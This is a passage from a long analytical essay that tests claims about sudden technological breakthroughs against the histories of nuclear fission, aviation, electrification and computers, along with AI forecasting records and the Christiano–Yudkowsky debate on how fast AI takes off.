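Yudkowsky's main evidence about nuclear insiders is that Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, less than four years before he built a reactor in which it did. The figure comes from Szilard's memoir *America 1938 through November 1940*. Around the beginning of February 1939, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University, to keep the subject secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, and therefore that a chain reaction could work. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said "Well, ten per cent," and Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

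Fermi was estimating whether a chain reaction was possible, and he gave no date. Each fission uses up one neutron, so a chain reaction requires each fission to release more than one on average, enough to make up for the neutrons that escape or that other atoms absorb. Nobody had yet measured this number, and Fermi later explained that a slightly higher or lower figure could have determined whether a chain reaction was possible. The Columbia physicists soon estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5. Giving odds of "ten per cent" before a measurement and revising them afterward is not obviously a mistake.

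The quotation is also one man's recollection, recorded long afterwards, of an argument in which events had proved him right. Fermi's behaviour that winter suggests that he took the possibility of a chain reaction seriously. He raised it at a conference in Washington on January 26. Three days later, back in New York, he gave his student Herbert Anderson a list of experiments to do. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a news release in late February quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on March 3, about a month after the conversation with Rabi.

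In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, another recollection, published in 1974, Anderson recalls Fermi saying to him that spring or soon afterwards, "We'll be the first to make the chain reaction." Yudkowsky believes Fermi also said, a year after his first estimate, that useful power from fission was fifty years off, but admits he kept no citation. Recent retellings make the exchange with Rabi sound broader than it was. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Rabi asks whether chain reactions are "the real deal", but in Szilard's version the doubt was whether fission released neutrons.

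Once physicists had seen the neutrons released by fission, few who worked on the reactor can have thought it was decades away. Germany, Britain and the United States began official work on uranium in 1939. According to Atomic Archive, by the time the reactor ran, the US Army had acquired land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the bomb project and was negotiating contracts for production-scale reactors. The Army would probably not have done this if its advisers had expected the experiment to fail.

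### The bomb that insiders thought was for the next generation

Insiders judged the bomb less well. In April 1939 Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could expect to separate enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that slow neutrons split, and that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". Weart reports that Joliot-Curie's team in Paris expected no bomb for many years, if ever. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought nobody could make one. Badash and colleagues conclude that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally saw a weapon as work for the next generation, but the United States exploded one six years later. This part of the nuclear story fits Yudkowsky's claim best, because many of the people who knew most misjudged how far off the bomb was.

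Those who dismissed the atomic bomb reasoned soundly about the design they had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. The online essay *Technology Forecasting* treats this kind of error as typical. Critics rule out one way of doing something and conclude that nobody will do it, although a technology needs only one way that works. If five independent routes each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

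The sum depends on the routes being independent, but in February 1939 they were not. Every plan for a fission chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released, which was still unknown, and if that number had been too low, every plan would have failed. Bohr was also roughly right about the effort involved. The American project cost two billion dollars and succeeded partly because it pursued several ways of producing fissile material at once.

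### Disbelief and secrecy

Yudkowsky points out that most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima in August 1945. But newspapers had discussed the idea freely six years earlier. The Evening Star in Washington put fission on its front page on January 28, 1939. In May a New York Times reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole a hundred miles across. The comedian Fred Allen was already joking about atom-smashing professors. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

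News of the research then became scarce. Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed in the spring of 1939, when the French team published its discovery of the neutrons. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi recalls that he, Szilard, Zinn and Anderson had privately agreed to delay their own papers. By the middle of 1940, American physicists were censoring themselves effectively. Chemists in California discovered plutonium that December and submitted two letters about it to the Physical Review, but the details were not published until after the war, as Bernstein describes in *Secrets*.

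The public's recognition lag for the reactor was therefore about two years and eight months. Secrecy, not disbelief, caused all of it, since nobody outside the project had heard a claim that they could reject. Disbelief leaves a record of people dismissing reports, as members of the Aéro-Club de France did with Weaver's letter about the Wrights, while secrecy leaves a gap in the journals. By the end of 1939, American physicists had noticed such a gap in the German literature on fission.

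Anyone who claims that AI has already passed a decisive point unnoticed should say whether people haven't seen the evidence or are misreading it. Public doubt is no evidence either way about a system that nobody outside the company has seen. But if millions of people already use the system, the claim has to be that they are misreading the evidence they have.

### The transistor and the sleeping beauties

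People can also accept an announcement and miss its importance. Physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories got the first transistor to amplify a signal in December 1947, and the company demonstrated it to the press on June 30, 1948. The New York Times gave it a few paragraphs the next day on page 46, at the end of a column of radio news. The newspaper accepted that the device worked and accurately described it as a possible replacement for vacuum tubes in radios, but left out nearly everything that later made it important. Electronics companies were more interested, and by 1952 dozens had paid Bell for a licence.

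The newspaper's recognition lag was thus one day from the announcement. It failed to foresee the economic effect, and in 1948 nobody could have checked a forecast of that effect by looking at the device.

Measuring how common delayed recognition is requires a count that doesn't start from famous cases, and research on citations comes closest to providing one. In *Sleeping Beauties in science* (2004), Anthony van Raan searched a large citation database for papers that other scientists had ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. He classified them by how long they were ignored, how few citations they received during that time (at most one a year on average in the most extreme category), and how many they received in the next four years. It was rare for a paper to be heavily cited after being ignored for a long time.

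Qing Ke and three colleagues questioned this rarity in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), because it depended on where the researcher set the cut-offs. They scored 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences, covering more than a century, without using any cut-offs. Their method draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For each year in between, it divides the shortfall below the line by that year's citations, or by one if there were none, then adds up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next year scores 90, while one whose citations rise steadily to the same peak scores zero.

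The scores ran continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties. Ke and his colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional, and that many papers gain recognition when researchers in another discipline start to use them. This supports a weak version of Yudkowsky's "very often", that specialists regularly overlook work that later proves useful. However, citations measure use rather than belief. Physicists had always known about the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete, yet it has one of the highest scores. The study also gives no reason to expect much from a neglected paper, since most papers that nobody cites never gain recognition.

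### AI forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts about AI test the claim more directly, because some people wrote down probabilities before the event. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. The tournament's subject experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely to happen so soon, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

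Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times. One such miss could be bad luck, and writers quote this one because it was so surprising. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, suggest a more persistent problem. According to If Anyone Builds It, its users expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Within two years, forecasters had come to think their first date was about sixteen years too late, though this doesn't prove that date wrong, because such AI had not yet arrived.

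Yudkowsky's own example from before 2017 is less clear. At a conference where prominent AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One was confident that no program would score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then between 50 and 60 per cent, and within months a program scored about 70 per cent. Progress was fast, but the forecast had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote about it. The silence is better evidence for him, because it showed that the researchers were hesitant to make predictions about the next two years even though they had talked easily about what was decades away.

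He also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Others answered a similar question about every task, and their figure was 44 years. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the first group had already given dates for several particular jobs and may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later. Even so, a difference of 77 years suggests that the respondents had no firm estimate.

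Forecasters can use the Olympiad and Metaculus forecasts, unlike the Wright and Fermi examples, to correct new predictions. If predictions about AI in the 2020s have tended to be too slow, a forecaster can measure the error and move new predictions of the same kind to earlier dates. This correction is safest for contests and tests with a clear score. It helps little in predicting when AI will show up in productivity figures, which these forecasts didn't cover.

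### What "decades away" is worth

The best reply to Yudkowsky accepts most of his history and his conclusion that an expert's saying "decades away" is only weak evidence that a breakthrough is distant. He grants that this doesn't mean success is near, though people who repeat the Wright story often leave that impression.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 per cent chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and then hears leading researchers say it is decades away. If researchers say this equally often whether AGI is near or far, the forecaster should stay at 10 per cent. If they say it 90 per cent of the time when AGI is far and 60 per cent of the time when it is near, the chance falls to about 7 per cent:

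0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07

The chance that AGI is near would rise only if researchers were more likely to say "decades" when it was near than when it was far. None of the cases above gives any reason to think that.

Quotations from mistaken sceptics are also overrepresented, because the famous examples come from technologies that did arrive. Anyone who keeps saying that such a technology is more than five years away will be wrong in the last five years, however good their reasons. Someone who had said this about a nuclear reactor every December from 1903 would have been right for 34 years and then wrong until the first one ran. In April 1914 Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that controlling the release of atomic energy did not seem at all promising. That assessment held for 28 years, but people quote his 1933 statement instead.

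The nuclear record also counts against Yudkowsky's view that things look the same to insiders until very near the end. Before December 1938, physicists had no good way to tell how far off a reactor was, because it depended on fission, which nobody had yet recognised. By the end of March 1939, they knew that uranium released neutrons when it split, and several started trying to build a reactor. The first one ran more than three and a half years later.

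## How long aviation, electricity and computers took to matter economically

By the end of 1908, newspaper readers in Europe and America knew that people could fly, but nobody could yet buy a ticket on a scheduled aeroplane. The recognition lag was over, but aviation would take decades more to matter economically. The length of this impact lag depends on the economic measure used, as it does for electricity and computers, which economists often use as precedents for AI.

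### Aviation

The first scheduled airline to use aeroplanes opened on January 1, 1914, ten years after Kitty Hawk. The St. Petersburg–Tampa Airboat Line, subsidised by the city of St. Petersburg, took one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay, in Florida, in about 23 minutes, for five dollars. It carried about 1,200 people in four months and closed when the winter visitors went home.

Governments bought aeroplanes in large numbers long before many people paid to fly as passengers. American manufacturers built 49 aeroplanes in 1914 and about 14,000 in 1918, but orders stopped when the war ended, and in 1920 they built fewer than 350. Someone measuring impact by factory output could have concluded in 1918 that the lag was 15 years, but would have had to abandon that conclusion by 1920.

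After the war, young American airlines earned most of their income from carrying mail. The US Post Office began flying letters in 1918, and a 1925 law let it pay private companies to carry them. A 1930 law tied these payments to the space an aeroplane offered for mail rather than the weight of mail on board. This rewarded airlines for buying larger aeroplanes, in which they could also sell seats.

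US airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926, so the forum post that likens ChatGPT to the Flyer is roughly right that people were paying to fly within two decades of Kitty Hawk. But a large ocean liner could carry that many passengers in three crossings.

The Douglas DC-3 went into service in 1936. It had 21 seats, 50 per cent more than the 14 in its predecessor, the DC-2, and cost only a little more to fly. If a flight cost 10 per cent more, the cost per seat fell by about 27 per cent (1.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.73). C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines, called it the first aeroplane that could make money just by carrying passengers. US airlines carried about 1.2 million passengers in 1938, less than one trip for every hundred Americans, and close to 60 million in 1960.

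| Measure | Date | Years after December 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| An airline flies passengers to a timetable | January 1914 | 10 |
| American factories build over 10,000 aeroplanes in a year | 1918 | about 15 |
| An airliner can cover its costs from fares | 1936 | about 33 |
| More people cross the Atlantic by air than by sea | 1957 or 1958 | about 54 |
| US airlines' revenue reaches 1 per cent of GDP | about 1979 | about 75 |

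The last date rests on airline revenue of roughly $27 billion in an economy of about $2.6 trillion. Even that overstates the airlines' share of the economy, because revenue includes money they passed on to fuel companies and aircraft makers. Writers who say that flight took thirty years to matter and those who say seventy-five can both be right, provided they name the measure. The arrival of the DC-3 is the most useful date for an investor in airlines, and the late 1950s for an owner of ocean liners.

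### How factories switched to electricity

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of a long impact lag in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short paper about why computers had not yet raised productivity. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) David (1990) pointed out that Edison's light bulb and first power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors were in 1990. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power for US factory machinery in 1899, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

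The energy analyst Warren Devine gives the horsepower figures behind these percentages, along with measures of manufacturing productivity, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power | Steam engines' share of power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
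| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 to 15 per cent in each of the three decades before 1919, and then by 72 per cent in the 1920s. Factories had switched half their power to electricity before productivity began to grow faster. The delay was due to how they used the motors.

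Until the late nineteenth century, a factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the entire factory could stop.

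When factory owners began buying electric motors in the 1880s, they usually put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This was sensible because the shafts were already in place, mechanics knew their faults, and the owner had to replace only the power source. Small workshops could save money, because a small steam engine burned about five times as much coal as a large one for the same work, and the Taftville mill could draw its power from a dam upriver. But the machines stayed where they were and people worked as they had before, an arrangement that lasted until 1962 at a shoe factory in Maine.

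In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own smaller motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 of these motors. Managers could now shut down one department, or run it overtime, without turning every shaft in the building. Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires* that this arrangement typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. Fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so the saving was at most 0.75 per cent of that cost (25 per cent of 3 per cent).

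Much larger gains were possible once each machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and move them when the work changed. Cranes could travel the length of the building. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up tons of iron. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding floor space. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

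In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive had often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied more of these reports than disappointed customers did. Still, the main advantage of electric motors was published about twenty years before it appeared in national productivity figures. An investor who read Crocker and expected manufacturing productivity to jump by 1905 would have been right about the technology but much too early.

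### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

Fitting a motor to every machine was expensive. Each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor had to handle only the group's average load plus a margin. Together, the individual motors therefore often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Engineers were still defending shared motors in 1926.

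*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) argues that the age of existing factories mattered more. An owner with a sound building full of working shafts had little to gain by scrapping it. Getting the full benefit of electricity required a new building, preferably single-storey with the machines in a line, and firms built many of these only when investment boomed in the 1920s. Electricity also became much cheaper in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, as regional power companies built large stations and connected them over wide areas. Changes in regulation helped by freeing the companies from the control of individual towns.

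Paul David and Gavin Wright track total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. If electrification caused the acceleration, its impact came about 40 years after the first factory motors in 1883.

How much credit electrification deserves for the productivity gains of the 1920s is disputed, and David and Wright themselves reject a purely technological explanation. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed, and by the 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use workers more efficiently, however their machines were powered. Devine also mentions the rise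 of large, professionally managed companies, which matured in the same years.

Richard Langlois, an economist at the University of Connecticut, thinks America's tolerance for letting new businesses destroy old ones may explain the decade's productivity growth better than electricity or the car does. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he points out that productivity rose across many sectors. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing, and attributed this to electrification and the change in the labour market. The breadth of the gains doesn't show which explanation is right, because cheap power and a competitive economy would both raise productivity in many industries. Their stronger evidence for electricity's role is that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, although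 well-managed industries might have both electrified more and used their capital better.

The most damaging objection comes from international comparisons. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and disputed that it brought a general productivity bonus. If motors alone had caused the American surge, other countries that installed them should have had a similar one. The factory histories show convincingly how electric motors raised output in particular plants, but they are weaker evidence that any country that electrifies can expect a boom forty years later.

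### Computers and Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review for The New York Times, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." That was 41 years after the US Army showed the electronic computer ENIAC to the press in February 1946.

Productivity growth slowed further after he wrote. David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that US output per hour grew by only 0.83 per cent a year from 1988 to 1996. That was half a percentage point less than in 1972–1988 and 2.25 points less than in 1950–1972. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.11 per cent a year.

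David sorts economists' explanations into three groups. Statisticians may have failed to measure what computers produced, computers may have been less useful or less widespread than people assumed, or the benefits may have been real but slow to arrive.

Daniel Sichel made a simple calculation in favour of the second explanation. Between 1987 and 1993 American businesses increased their stock of computer hardware by about 17 per cent a year and their software by about 15 per cent. But hardware earned only about 0.9 per cent of national income, and software about 0.7 per cent. Their contribution to economic growth was therefore small:

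0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

A technology can be on every desk, as Solow saw, and still be too small a part of the economy to change the national figures much. David accepted that this might be true but thought it didn't explain why total factor productivity growth had collapsed. He preferred the third explanation, which he had drawn from electricity.

He was at least partly right. US output per hour had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s, but from 1995 to about 2004 it grew by between 2.5 and 3 per cent a year. Some of the rise came from industries that made computers and chips, and some from industries that used them, such as retailing. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, say that information technology played a key role in this growth and that it helped to resolve Solow's paradox. They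 work for Google, which has an interest in the subject, but many economists would agree. They also note that the effect weakened in the decade before the COVID pandemic.

Computers took about half a century from ENIAC, or about 25 years from the microprocessor, to measurably raise national productivity growth. David's comparison with electricity starts from the microprocessor, which makes the two histories look more alike. But Rousseau (2003) describes electricity as more broadly adopted than computers, and the productivity slowdown as stronger in the computer era.

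### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson combined the first and third explanations in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and that keeps improving and leading to further inventions, must also invest in training, new procedures and new ways of organising work. National accounts don't count most of this spending as investment. Productivity is therefore understated while companies are making these investments and overstated when they begin to benefit from them.

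Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. It buys a computer system and takes ten workers off production for two years to redesign the business around it. Annual sales fall to $9 million, and a statistician records a 10 per cent fall in output per worker. The ten workers are producing better procedures, worth perhaps $1 million a year, but the statistician doesn't count this work because the firm doesn't sell it. In the third year all 100 workers return to production and the firm sells $11 million of goods. The statistician records a 22 per cent jump, although sales are only 10 per cent higher than before the redesign. Part of that 10 per cent is a return on the $2 million the firm spent on the redesign, but the statistician has no record of that asset and attributes the whole gain to productivity.

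A graph of the gap between measured and true productivity is roughly J-shaped, dipping below zero and later rising above it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment accompanying computer hardware and software would raise the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

That figure depends on how much hidden investment there was, which they inferred largely from share prices. Those prices implied that companies' computers were worth far more than the equipment cost. The difference could represent reorganisation and training, but it could also represent monopoly profits or investors' excitement.

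The J-curve is also awkward to use in forecasting, because companies preparing for a large gain and companies wasting their money can both look unproductive for years. David concedes in his 2000 paper that an economy may put a lot of resources into efforts that lead nowhere and that a productivity gain is never assured. A forecaster can infer very little from a dip in productivity without separate evidence that the reorganised firms are doing better.

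### Adoption lags in many countries

The histories of electricity and computers come mainly from the United States. The widest data come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A follow-up, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and estimates an average of 42 years. It also separates when a country adopts a technology from how much the country uses it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extends the list to 31 technologies and estimates 41 years. The three figures agree closely, but they come from similar models and overlapping data, so they are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

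An earlier version of the first study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), explains the method and reports an average lag of 47 years from invention to adoption. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of the growth in its use, which is steep soon after adoption and flattens later, rather than looking up when the first ship or telephone arrived. For steam and motor merchant ships, this gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The US lag was 25 years, counted from an American inventor's steamboat patent in 1788. The method fails fairly often. Of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, 394 produced an adoption date more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded them along with 51 imprecise results.

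The 45-year average measures how long countries took to start using a technology, which may happen long before any economic measure changes. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* finds that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced ones. The average also includes poor countries, and the United States and Britain adopted most technologies much sooner. Sub-Saharan African countries adopted passenger aviation 22 years later than the average country, and air freight 33 years later. The average therefore doesn't show how long a new technology takes to become important, and its closeness to the 40 years of American electrification is a coincidence.

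The lags also vary widely around the average, with a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39 in the 2008 version. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. In general, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, or about 21 years shorter for one invented fifty years after another. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before digital technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that lagging countries caught up with leading ones three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones.

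Some of the shortening may come from the data. The records stop in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn used only pairs of countries and technologies with more than ten years of observations. That rule would exclude a country that took up the internet very late but could include one that took up railways a century late. They also say that the trend cannot continue forever, since a lag cannot fall below zero. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI to spread between countries faster than electricity did, but the data do not show how much faster companies will reorganise once they have it.

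### Causes of the lag, and which ones software can shorten

Poor performance held aviation back the longest. Engineers spent three decades improving engines, wings and bodies before an airliner could cover its costs. Poor performance explains much less of electricity's lag, because factories could buy reliable motors of more than one horsepower from 1885. A software developer can send an improved version to every customer in a day, while an airline that wanted a DC-3 had to buy one and retire another plane. It is a separate question whether usefulness then rises smoothly or jumps when performance passes some threshold.

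Cost is also less of an obstacle for software. Ben-Ishai and colleagues list low copying costs among the features that made digital technology so influential. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing, while a second motor cost nearly as much as the first. This is less true of AI than of a word processor, because every use of AI takes computing power, which requires building chips, data centres and power stations.

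Electricity and computers were slow to matter economically mostly because they needed complementary investment, which is spending on buildings, equipment and reorganisation, before they were much use. David includes new plant, skills, forms of organisation and laws among the changes a general-purpose technology needs, and he expects them to take decades. Software can shorten the physical part, since a company can rearrange an office process without altering the building. It does less to shorten the delays that occur when managers must agree on who does what, or when an old system still works well enough to keep.

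Regulation can lengthen the lag or shorten it. The US government paid for airmail and, from 1926, licensed pilots and inspected aircraft, which made it easier to sell tickets to nervous travellers. State regulation helped power companies grow. Programmers cannot speed up legislation or court decisions, and the lag for AI will probably be longest in fields such as medicine, where a company needs permission before it can sell.

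Skill shortages may shrink more than they did with earlier computers. A conventional program needs exact instructions for every step, but Ben-Ishai and colleagues point out that modern AI systems can learn from examples. Workers can also instruct many of these systems in ordinary language, though they still have to learn which tasks to hand over and how to check the results.

Computers are the best guide to how much these advantages matter, because software was already cheap to copy when Solow made his remark. In 1987 a company could put a spreadsheet program on another machine for little more than the price of the program. National productivity growth still took about another eight years to rise. Cheap copying helped get computers onto desks, but it did not make offices reorganise around them.

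New firms can avoid part of this delay. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Carrying power round the corners would have been difficult with belts and shafts, but was easy with electric wires. Keating could plan the building around electricity because it had no old factory on the site to write off. Owners of existing factories, who employed far more people, mostly waited until the 1920s.

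## Why first versions are weak and why usefulness can still arrive suddenly

Aeroplanes needed about three decades of improvement before an airline could support itself on passenger fares. If new technologies usually start out this weak and improve gradually, people should have plenty of warning before AI becomes economically significant, because weaker versions will already be earning money. But sometimes one more small improvement makes a useless machine useful, and then people get much less warning.

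### Weak first versions

A writer on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, proposed that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to carry a message about as long as two tweets, and failed completely after three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. The first laser produced a spot too faint to photograph for publication.

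The writer attributes this to people racing to do something first, who improve only the qualities they need for it and sacrifice others. The crew that flew a First World War bomber nonstop across the Atlantic needed range but not bombs. They took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his competitors pursued designs that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get working.

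Progress then often speeds up. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double the speed of an Atlantic crossing, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled it twice in less than 40. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser appeared in 1960. Computer hardware is an exception, since its progress stayed smooth through several changes in the underlying technology.

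These claims are impressions, which the writer did not test statistically. The post also claims that rapid progress usually precedes a major advance and that experts disagree about what will work until somebody does it. The writer saw a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of the four claims is mostly wrong. If the claims were independent and equally doubtful, each would have about a 16 per cent chance of being mostly wrong, since 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. Most of the examples were originally candidates for a study of sudden jumps. One reader suggested that computers, guns and mobile phones, which developed more gradually, might teach different lessons, and the writer basically agreed.

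The pattern is also partly true by definition, because the first working demonstration counts as the first version however badly it performs. Forecasters need to know how long it then took to produce a useful version, and that time varies widely. Surgeons successfully used a laser on an eye within 18 months of the laser's invention. The second Atlantic cable came eight years after the first, and an airliner that could cover its costs came 33 years after the Wright Flyer.

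The writer's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and they had very little fissile material, so they solved many practical problems before testing anything. The writer thinks that without those pressures they would probably have built a useless test device first. Another reader strongly disagreed, arguing that the hardest part was getting enough fissile material. This is a good objection, because the amount the first designs needed to explode properly was already enough to destroy a city, so the physicists may not have been able to start with a weaker bomb that used less material.

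### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Flyer

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, predicted in 2018 that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, and he put the current rate at 3 or 4 per cent. If he is right, AI will visibly transform the economy for years before growth becomes explosive. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this online in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay near 5 per cent until AI suddenly killed everyone.

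A week later, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, discussed the Wright brothers. Christiano thought AI would develop like computers, cars, trains or solar panels, and accused Yudkowsky of expecting it to develop like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily point to the Wright Flyer. Christiano answered that "you have to make the wright flyer much better before it's important", and that aviation became more like an industry as people made those improvements.

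He argues that few people work on an invention at first because its first version is worth little, and making it valuable takes a lot of work. As it becomes more valuable, it attracts more people and money. Once thousands of people are looking for improvements, few large and easy ones remain, so progress gets steadier as a technology becomes more important. On this view, slightly worse systems will already have been doing whatever the first world-changing AI can do.

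When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again, Cotra specified that Christiano expects smooth progress in measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody in 1903 was trying to increase the height people could fly, so a jump in that measure would not count against his view.

Yudkowsky disputed the inference that similar technologies have similar impact. He argued that a precursor can contain 95 per cent of the final technology without having even 10 per cent of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor ran, the same pile of uranium and graphite was almost able to sustain a chain reaction. The Wrights built earlier machines, but none of them was an aeroplane that flew 80 per cent slower. He knew of no company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Chimpanzees share at least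 95 per cent of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

The reactor illustrates how this can happen without any break in the physics. Suppose each fission leads on average to *k* further fissions. After *n* rounds, the number of fissions per round has changed by a factor of *k*ⁿ. Yudkowsky compared values of *k* just below and just above one, and over 10,000 rounds the difference is huge:

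0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1/22,000

1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

An increase of 0.002 in *k* turns a reaction that dies away into one that grows 22,000-fold.

He also doubted that heavy investment in a field prevents surprises. In 1903 the world spent far more on other forms of transport than the Wrights spent on the Flyer, and little of that money went into anything similar. Companies could likewise put a trillion dollars into AI while a small team outside that effort builds the system that matters.

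Christiano agreed that progress can jump in neglected areas. He used this to explain AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, and raised this to about ten by the end of the conversation. But he pressed Yudkowsky for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of important technologies that had improved as suddenly as Yudkowsky expected AI to.

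### Testing the arguments on flight and fission

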